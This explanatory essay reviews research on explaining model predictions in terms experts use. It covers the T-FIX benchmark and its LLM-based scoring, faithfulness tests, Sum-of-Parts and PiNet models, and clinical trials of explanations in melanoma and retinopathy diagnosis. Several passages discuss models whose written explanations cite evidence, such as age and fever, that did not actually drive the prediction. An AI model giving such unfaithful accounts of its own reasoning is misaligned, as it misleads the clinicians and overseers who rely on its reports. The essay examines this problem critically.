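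One reading is that o3 did the job well. The sepsis list supports this. It consists largely of standard tools such as SIRS, lactate levels and the shock index, and a clinician starting from scratch would probably have listed most of them.

The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what you are shown first, as may have happened with the software's colon outlines. The experts mostly had a list to approve, and it is easier to strike out a wrong item than to notice a missing one.

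The lists show some signs of having been only lightly edited. "I think" counts as hedging under one politeness criterion and as a sign of subjectivity under another, although the researchers had asked o3 for criteria that don't overlap. The cardiac list includes changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace, with a remark that the link to cardiac arrest is "rare but possible". In the interviews, cardiac experts objected to a definition that counted a 30-year-old as being of advanced age. (The current list uses 65.) The surgical experts pointed out that a lymph node on their list, though a useful landmark, isn't visible in every case. The experts noticed these problems when they saw the criteria applied.

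So the 90% shows that the experts found little to reject in o3's draft, though they might have written a different list themselves. Testing that would require experts to write their own lists without seeing the draft. This matters to anyone extending the benchmark, because the instructions for adding a new field make expert review of the criteria optional. Without that review, the score would measure agreement with o3's reading of the literature.

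### Does the pipeline apply them correctly?

Six doctoral students in machine learning, all co-authors of the paper, checked the pipeline's output on 35 explanations, five per task. The explanations contained 295 claims, of which 211 reached the scoring stage. Two students judged each explanation, rating output 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly correct or borderline, and 0 if it was wrong. Cohen's kappa measures how much the two agreed beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

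| Stage | Average accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 0.871 | 0.402 |
| Scoring against the criteria | 0.923 | 0.405 |

The accuracies are high, but the students agreed only moderately about the two stages that need expert judgement. Agreement was lowest for sepsis, with a kappa of 0.35. The low agreement may be partly an artefact, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers fall in one category. The students had met the experts several times to learn how to judge, but they weren't clinicians or astronomers, and they were judging the machine's labels rather than writing their own.

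A bigger problem is that the same figures, to three decimals, appear in the earlier version of the paper, whose pipeline used GPT-4o instead of GPT-5-mini and had no grouping stage. A new study would be very unlikely to reproduce every number, so the validation probably describes the old pipeline. If so, the stage that the researchers revised most has no published accuracy of its own.

In interviews, experts mostly accepted the scores for plain evidence, such as "thank you" in a message or a light curve that rises quickly to a peak. They disagreed more about claims that depend on context. The pipeline gave full marks to a claim that "we" conveyed solidarity, but the experts called it a partial match because the word referred to an institution. The pipeline also gave full marks to a claim that a decline in brightness at all wavelengths confirmed a type Ia supernova, although many short-lived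 events fade like that.

The sepsis experts' more basic objection was that clinicians reason more flexibly than a checklist with thresholds allows, and that a risk factor such as age makes sepsis more likely without being a sign of it. In the example, "She is 72" gets as high a score as the fever and the racing heart together.

### How six models scored

The researchers tested six models that were current in January 2026 on 100 inputs from each dataset: GPT-5.2-Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used four prompting strategies. In the plain prompt, they asked for an answer and a few sentences of explanation. In the others, they asked the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), question itself (Socratic prompting), or break the task into smaller questions. For each task, the table gives the lowest and highest averages among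 the 24 combinations of model and prompt, along with how well the highest-scoring combination performed on the task itself.

| Task | Criteria | Lowest | Highest | Performance of the highest scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic maps | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 | squared error 0.058 |
| Supernovae | 7 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 19% correct |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.64 | 0.90 | squared error 0.88 |
| Emotion | 18 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 30% correct |
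| Gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | IoU 0.29 |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 45% correct |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 59% correct |

*T-FIX* attributes the low medical scores to the difficulty of clinical reasoning, but the criteria may matter just as much. The 19 politeness criteria cover greetings, questions, slang, praise and sentences that begin with "you", so almost any remark about a message's wording will match one of them. A remark about a patient has to meet a numerical threshold, and often several at once. The prompts also differ, since each surgery prompt included ten worked examples with sample explanations that the models could imitate.

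The paper also reports that no prompting strategy consistently helps, but two fairly consistently hurt. Socratic prompting and breaking the task into smaller questions each scored lower than the plain prompt in 36 of 42 pairs of model and task. Chain-of-thought scored lower in 23 and higher in 19. The likely reason is that both weaker strategies required the model to describe its questions and answers in three to five sentences, and sentences that raise questions leave less room for evidence.

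Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. When the researchers repeated part of the test with two other evaluators, the broad pattern for cosmic maps held, with the two Claude models at the bottom each time, but the pattern for surgery did not. GPT-5.2-Pro's surgery explanations ranked last of six when GPT-5-mini scored them (0.54), second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.68) and first with Qwen2.5-VL (0.69). The researchers describe the pipeline as robust to the choice of evaluator, but that is hard to reconcile with the surgery results.

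### Aligned explanations of wrong answers

As the table shows, explanations can score well even when most of the answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini classified only 19% of the astronomical objects correctly, choosing from 14 classes, but its explanations scored 0.89. In surgery, the highest-scoring model marked zones that overlapped with the correct ones by only 0.29. For cardiac arrest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the most aligned explanations but got 45% of the answers right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got 68% right and its explanations scored lower, at 0.53.

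Across tasks and strategies, the researchers found mostly weak or statistically insignificant correlations between accuracy and alignment. They calculate that with 100 inputs they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but only 52% for one of 0.2 and 17% for one of 0.1. A strong link is unlikely, but they could easily have missed a weak one, so describing the two as "orthogonal" overstates the result a little.

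The cardiac labels may also make a link harder to see. A patient counts as positive if three or more vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen level, leave the normal range within two minutes. These changes are a sign of deterioration but may not lead to an arrest. A model that reasoned about cardiac arrest exactly like a cardiologist could therefore be marked wrong.

The score also doesn't measure how much of the relevant evidence an explanation covers. An explanation that said only "She is 72" would get a perfect score, even if the patient also had dangerously low blood pressure. The researchers did look at coverage across whole datasets, and found that the models drew on the criteria more evenly in the tasks with higher scores, such as politeness and emotion. But they measured evenness with entropy, which can reach higher values when there are more criteria, and those two tasks have by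 far the most.

The score also doesn't show whether a reason produced the answer or was added afterwards. A model could base its sepsis prediction on the glucose reading, then write about age and fever because medical texts do, and its explanation would score higher than one that truthfully cited glucose. *T-FIX* treats faithfulness as a separate matter and doesn't test it.

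## Does an explanation in expert features show what the model relied on, and does it help experts?

A set of masks can mislead, like a written explanation that cites age and fever when the model used glucose. For example, a network might look for pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats far more pneumonia patients and has staff who place a metal marker in the corner of every image. The network could learn that the marker predicts pneumonia and make little use of the lungs. If an explanation of its output then outlines both lungs, a radiologist will find it sensible because pneumonia occurs there, but it will be wrong about what the network relied on.

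Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Expert alignment is plausibility to specialists. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from localization, which measures how well an explanation overlaps with objects people have annotated. The FIXScore measures localization when it uses outlines of organs.

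Researchers usually test faithfulness by hiding part of the input and running the model again. Suppose the network gives one X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. If covering the lungs lowers the probability to 0.85 and covering the marker lowers it to 0.30, the marker evidently mattered more. Elisha and colleagues hide the 10% of pixels that an explanation ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track how the output changes.

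The wrong explanation would get the higher FIXScore here. Exact outlines of the two lungs each have an ExpertAlign of 1, while a group that contains only the marker scores 0 because the marker lies outside all 14 anatomical structures. The calculation never runs the model, so the score would be the same if the network had not used the lungs at all.

Hiding pixels has its own weakness, since an X-ray with blacked-out lungs is unlike the images the model was trained on. Elisha and colleagues tried blurring and random noise as well as black pixels, and the trends were similar. Another check is to scramble the model's learned parameters. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* points out that if a heatmap looks much the same afterwards, it is hard to attribute to anything the model had learned.

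The marker example is invented, but dermatology has real cases. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes include rulers or surgeons' ink marks, and networks can learn to associate these with a diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a heatmap can then mislead a doctor. If the heatmap highlights the lower left of a lesion, the dermatologist looks there, finds a known sign of melanoma, and assumes that the network used it. But the heatmap shows only where the network responded, and that area may also contain ink.

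A faithful explanation also has to address the right question. In an example from Elisha and colleagues, the texture of a dog's fur may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". In surgery, the outline of the hepatocystic triangle might explain why a model looked for a safe zone there, but wouldn't explain why the model marked one part as safe and another as dangerous.

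### Sum-of-Parts

One way to get a faithful explanation is to build a model that has to make its prediction from the explanation. You and colleagues, whose theorems compared groups with single features, also built such a model, called Sum-of-Parts. It turns an existing network *h* into a new model *f*:

f(x) = c₁ · h(g₁ ⊙ x) + c₂ · h(g₂ ⊙ x) + … + c_m · h(g_m ⊙ x)

Here *g*₁ to *g*_m are masks, and *g* ⊙ *x* is the input with everything outside the mask set to zero. The numbers *c*₁ to *c*_m are weights.

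A component called the group generator proposes the masks. For photographs, it divides the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each mask keeps the 20% with the highest scores, or about 39 patches. The model uses up to 20 masks, which may overlap and needn't be connected. The original network, whose parameters don't change during training, then makes a separate prediction from each masked image. A group selector gives each group a weight, and many of the weights are exactly zero, so a reader has fewer groups to look at. The model then adds up the weighted predictions.

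Suppose three groups in a photograph of a beagle have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the frozen network gives them scores of 8, 4 and 1 for "beagle". Multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of 4, 1.2 and 0.2. The new model's score is their sum, 5.4, so the three contributions account for the whole score.

This explanation is exact for the new model but doesn't explain the original network. Given the whole photograph, the original network might combine an ear from one group with a paw from another, which the new model can't do unless some group contains both. A hospital that already uses the original network would have to switch to the new model to benefit from its explanations.

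The switch can greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-S, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, the error rate rose from 0.097 for the original network to 0.267 for Sum-of-Parts. Sum-of-Parts still had the lowest error among the models of this kind that You and colleagues tested. The error rose less on a reading-comprehension task, from 0.318 to 0.366. On the maps of cosmic matter, the squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.025. By the theorem, groups can bring the error to zero if they match the terms of the target function, so these groups evidently don't match what the original networks compute.

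The groups match the outlined objects fairly well. Their average IoU was 0.630, compared with 0.511 for the next best method, even though the model wasn't trained on outlines. Their size also limits the score, since a group that covers a fifth of the image can't have an IoU above 0.5 with an object that fills two fifths of it.

You et al. also used the groups to check whether the model relied on the background. Objects made up 64.9% of what the model used when it classified a photograph correctly, compared with 57.3% when it was wrong. An explanation limited to objects couldn't have shown this difference.

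A test with people was less conclusive. Paid online workers saw a photograph with the model's groups for four possible classes and guessed which class it had predicted. They did this for 100 photographs per method, with three workers for each. The results varied so much that no explanation method was clearly better than the others. The workers had no relevant expertise, so the test also provides little evidence about specialists.

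### Voids and clusters

You and colleagues worked with cosmologists to find which structures in a map of cosmic matter help predict Ω_m (the share of matter) and σ_8 (its unevenness). Groups that counted as voids had an average weight of 50.7% in predictions of Ω_m and 41.5% in predictions of σ_8. For clusters, the averages were 34.0% and 28.5%. Many void groups had a weight of 100%, which means the model based the whole prediction on that one group. You and colleagues note that this fits earlier work by Matilla and colleagues, who found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

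This is a good example of what expert features can add. "The model relied on a void" is a claim about physics that cosmologists can compare with other work, whereas being told that it relied on 871 pixels would mean nothing to them.

However, the labels are looser than they sound. A group counted as a void if more than 60% of its pixels were below average and its total was too. On the FIX benchmark, a whole map treated as one group scored 0.548, so at least that share of a typical map is void or cluster, and clusters are rare. A group therefore needs only slightly more dark pixels than usual to count as a void. A group counted as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels were very bright. Since a group has about 871 pixels, 14 bright ones would be enough, and the prediction might depend mostly on the other 857.

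The weights also describe a model whose squared error is almost three times that of the network that cosmologists would want to understand. That network may use voids in the same way, but these results can't show whether it does.

### When the sum is exact but still misleads

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue more generally that an explanation should construct the prediction, not rationalize it afterwards. They call this "explanatory alignment", and it does not involve experts. For this, the model itself must produce the importance scores, a simple operation must turn them into the prediction, and they must apply to features people can interpret.

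Their networks, called PiNets, work as follows. For an input *x*, the network computes a coefficient π_i(*x*) for each interpretable feature *z*_i, which may simply be a pixel. The prediction is a constant plus the sum of the coefficients multiplied by the features:

ŷ = a + Σ π_i(x) · z_i

An experiment in Expert Features shows that a faithful explanation can be useless to a reader. It compared several versions of the model, trained on artificial images in which the relevant pixels were known. One version, whose component for computing the coefficients was too simple, classified the images accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The coefficients added up to the prediction but looked like noise.

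The opposite problem is harder to detect. A PiNet computes each coefficient from the whole input, so the coefficient of a lung pixel can depend on the marker in the corner. The network could learn to give lung pixels high coefficients only when the marker is present. The sum would be exact and include only lung pixels, but it would still mislead a radiologist about what drove the prediction.

Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation robust if it doesn't depend on context outside what it highlights. To test this, they keep only the highlighted parts and run the network again. If the lung coefficients fall sharply once the marker is removed, the network relied on the marker.

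Sum-of-Parts has a milder version of the problem. Each prediction comes from one masked image, but the group generator sees the whole image when it chooses the masks. A mask's shape could therefore reveal the class, for example if the generator always chose the top left for beagles. You et al. checked this by training other models to guess the class from the masks alone. One kind of model was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance level for about 1,000 classes. A simpler kind was right 2.62% of the time, so the masks seem to carry a little information about the class.

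Another design avoids the problem by computing each piece of evidence from one small patch. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained such a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It scores overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels and averages the scores to make its prediction. A marker in one corner can affect the scores of only the patches that contain it.

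The network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, classifying 90.6% of images correctly compared with 91.4%. On ten outside datasets, it was sometimes better and sometimes clearly worse. Djoumessi and colleagues think the design works here because early retinopathy consists of tiny, separate lesions. They expect worse explanations for advanced disease, where damage can cover much of the retina. How much accuracy is lost in exchange for a faithful explanation therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence comes in separate parts.

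The highlighted patches also agreed with expert knowledge, although the model was trained only on labels for whether each image showed disease. In images that three ophthalmologists had annotated, about 95% of the highlighted patches contained a lesion, compared with 66% for a standard heatmap method applied to the ordinary network. This is about as close as any of these models comes to an explanation that is both faithful and aligned with experts, although the patches are fixed squares rather than outlines of lesions.

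### Patterns that experts have no name for

A more basic objection to expert features is that a model may have found something real that experts don't know about. An explanation limited to experts' units would then leave out the most interesting part of what the model learned.

The FIX benchmark cannot reward such a discovery. If a network found a faint texture at the edge of the lung that really precedes pneumonia, the group of pixels showing it would overlap little with any anatomical structure and score close to 0, much like the metal marker. Low expert alignment can mean that a model is relying on an artefact or on a real signal that the experts don't know about.

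Chess provides the best evidence that unfamiliar patterns can be worth learning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a system that became stronger than any human by playing only against itself. They developed a method to extract concepts from the network that appeared to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving such positions.

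Four players are a small group, and a player can solve positions better without being able to say what the concept is. But these players were among the people least likely to learn something new about chess from a few examples. If Schut and colleagues had accepted only concepts that grandmasters already recognized, they would have discarded the ones they were looking for.

Chess is an unusually easy field in which to check a model's unfamiliar ideas. AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its ideas are sound, and players can test an idea by playing it out. An unfamiliar pattern in a diagnostic network is more suspect because networks often learn from rulers and markers in the images. Doctors would need separate evidence, such as evidence that the pattern still predicts the disease at hospitals with different equipment.

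*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) cites a medical example of this uncertainty. In a study by Kimeswenger and colleagues, a network and a group of pathologists used different parts of tissue slides to recognize the same skin cancer. The network may have detected something the pathologists missed, or it may have used features that don't make sense to people.

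A defender of expert features can reply that experts still need to connect new knowledge to what they already know. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, which they had read fluently for most of their lives. The same positions would have taught a beginner very little. Lage and colleagues' experiments with imaginary aliens also suggest that people take longer to use an explanation when they have to learn new units. So even a newly discovered pattern is probably best described in familiar terms, such as "a faint texture along the lower edge of the left lung".

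This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker role for expert features than the benchmark gives them. Expert features would be reference points for describing whatever the model used, including things that aren't expert features. A score for agreement with experts would then measure how easy an explanation is to read, and a low score would be a reason to investigate the model rather than discard the explanation.

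Limiting the explanation to expert features is also different from limiting the model to them. If only the explanation has to use expert features, an unfamiliar pattern still affects the prediction, but the explanation leaves it out. Requiring the model itself to use them prevents this, but loses any benefit from the pattern. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues chose to limit the model. They accept that the system may lose its ability to recognize patterns that people don't see, and argue that doctors gain more from explanations they can check.

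Their results showed no loss of accuracy. Their system had a balanced accuracy of 81%, and an ordinary network had 80%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly.) But the test used only about 200 images, and each figure is uncertain by about plus or minus five percentage points, so a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

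### What dermatologists did with their own criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system whose explanations are among the closest to explanations in expert features that anyone has tested on specialists. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and moles. They chose signs from a list of established criteria, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and marked where each one appeared. The researchers then trained a network to detect these criteria. The system diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two signs of it. The explanation names the criteria and outlines the region for each.

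The explanation is guaranteed to reflect how the model gets from criteria to diagnosis, since the diagnosis is just a count. It isn't guaranteed to reflect how the model gets from pixels to criteria, because the outlines come from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that estimates which regions mattered. The researchers also trained the network so that its heatmaps would match the regions the dermatologists had marked. Its heatmaps matched other clinicians' regions better than an ordinary network's did, with a Dice score of 0.48 instead of 0.39. But because training rewarded the network for matching such regions, this agreement is weaker evidence that it reasons like a dermatologist than if it had arisen without that training.

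For the trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Each clinician saw 14 lesions, one of them twice.

The later eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues left out the round in which dermatologists worked without the model's help. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images after seeing only the model's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later with its explanation added. The table also includes the trial by Djoumessi and colleagues, in which six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy.

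| | Melanoma, 2024 | Melanoma, eye tracking | Retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 | 6 |
| Accuracy without AI | 66.2% | not tested | 61.1% |
| Accuracy with AI diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy with diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| Effect of explanation on confidence | up 12% | not measured | no significant change |
| Effect of explanation on trust in the AI | up 18% | not measured | not measured |

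In both trials that included a round without AI, the AI's diagnosis alone accounted for most of the improvement. The explanation added 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points, and only the gain in the eye-tracking study was statistically significant. With 16 images per dermatologist, 2.8 points is less than half an image. Thirty-four of the dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

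Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues suggest that their result was clearer than the earlier one because participants had fewer other questions to answer, the network was more accurate, and participants saw only the explanation the network was most confident about. The two trials may also have found the same small effect, with chance putting one of them above the threshold for significance.

In both melanoma trials, every participant saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain could come from practice. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but a doctor can get better at a task without remembering any particular image. A trial that gave half the participants the explanations first would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

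To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the network in the eye-tracking study separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria. The diagnosis no longer follows from the criteria, so the system could diagnose melanoma for one reason and display another. The only significant gain in accuracy therefore came from the system whose explanations were less closely tied to its diagnoses. Much else changed between the two studies, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is harmful. But a dermatologist may benefit from having a real sign of melanoma pointed out, whether or not the network used it.

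### Confidence and trust

The largest effects in the 2024 trial were on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by 12%, and their trust in the system, which rose by 18%. Their accuracy hardly changed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* warns against treating confidence as a benefit in itself and recommends studying it together with accuracy and error detection. A doctor who is more confident but no more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

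More trust in the system is useful if its diagnoses are correct. When the system was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 11 percentage points, so they don't rule out a harmful effect.

Some of the increase in trust may have come from something other than expert features. With the explanations, clinicians also saw whether the evidence for each criterion was strong or weak, which they didn't see in the round with the diagnosis alone. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the explanations' different parts.

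When a clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the system more if it gave the same criteria that the clinician had chosen in the first round, but the correlation was weak (0.23). For moles, it was slightly negative (−0.10). The system usually gave "melanoma simulator" as its reason for diagnosing a mole, because one annotator had chosen this label for most of the moles. Many participants disagreed with the label.

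Agreement was low even among the clinicians. The criteria that two clinicians chose for the same lesion had an average Dice score of 0.28, and the system agreed with clinicians about as well, at 0.27. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues call this "strong alignment", which is fair only in the sense that the system did as well as another clinician would.

Experience may affect how much clinicians benefit from explanations. In the 2024 trial, those who used dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying lens) more regularly gained slightly more, and those who rarely used it did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone. This fits the idea that expert features help people who already know them. But the eye-tracking study found no such pattern when it measured experience in years.

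### Faster decisions in eye screening

The retinopathy trial was a cleaner test of its explanations, because the ophthalmologists saw the network's confidence in both AI conditions and the explanation added only boxes around up to 12 patches with the strongest evidence. Each condition used 60 images, split equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the images so that the network classified exactly 75% of them correctly.

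The boxes seemed most helpful for mild disease, which is hard to see. Accuracy on these images was 48.3% without AI, 61.7% with the AI's diagnosis alone, and 73.3% with both the diagnosis and the boxes. Even there, the difference between the two AI conditions wasn't statistically significant. The trial had only six participants, so it could have detected only a large effect, and three of them were also study authors.

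The effect on speed was clearer. The ophthalmologists took 15.9 seconds per image with the diagnosis alone and 11.7 seconds with the boxes. But in the eye-tracking study, explanations raised dermatologists' average number of fixations, or brief pauses of the eye, from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the system. A likely reason for the difference is that the boxes showed ophthalmologists where to look for tiny lesions, while the dermatologists had text to read and outlines to check on a lesion they could already see.

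When the network was wrong, the boxes had no detectable effect on accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues find this encouraging because earlier studies found that AI support can make doctors' decisions worse when the AI is wrong. But the network was wrong on only 15 images in each condition, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

### Expert features against heatmaps

None of these trials compared expert features with heatmaps as aids to diagnosis. The melanoma trials compared an explanation with no explanation. Djoumessi and colleagues compared their patches with heatmaps only on how well each located lesions, and no ophthalmologist made a diagnosis with a heatmap. The dermatologists who advised on the 2024 study rejected coloured heatmaps because the colours covered the lesion and they had to keep switching back to the original photograph. That is a reason to draw outlines, but not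 specifically to use expert features, because an outline can surround any group of pixels, whether or not experts have a name for it.

Reviews of other studies don't fill this gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven used methods that score pixels or regions, and only six used explanations built on concepts, which are the most similar to expert features. In two of the studies it cites, clinicians preferred concepts to gradient-based heatmaps for clinical relevance. Explanations based on concepts or examples were also associated with better decisions in several studies, while the effect of heatmaps on decisions was less clear. But this comparison is between studies with different tasks and participants, and the review rates about 60% of the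 studies as having a high risk of bias.

Some of the better studies found that heatmaps add little to a diagnosis. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI system with heatmaps during real shifts and didn't change their diagnoses. The dermatologists' criteria had similarly small effects, so there is no clear sign yet that expert features improve decisions more than heatmaps do.

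Most of the evidence also comes from artificial conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used their own devices and couldn't go back to an earlier image during an examination the way they would at work. In the melanoma trials, half of the lesions were melanomas, and doctors had no information about the patient.

Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies of trust that Ud Din and colleagues found, but there is less evidence that they improve safety. Only six studies explicitly tested their effect on safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose, and two of those found a benefit. In one of the six, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. In another, which gave 28 clinicians a breast cancer task, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate.
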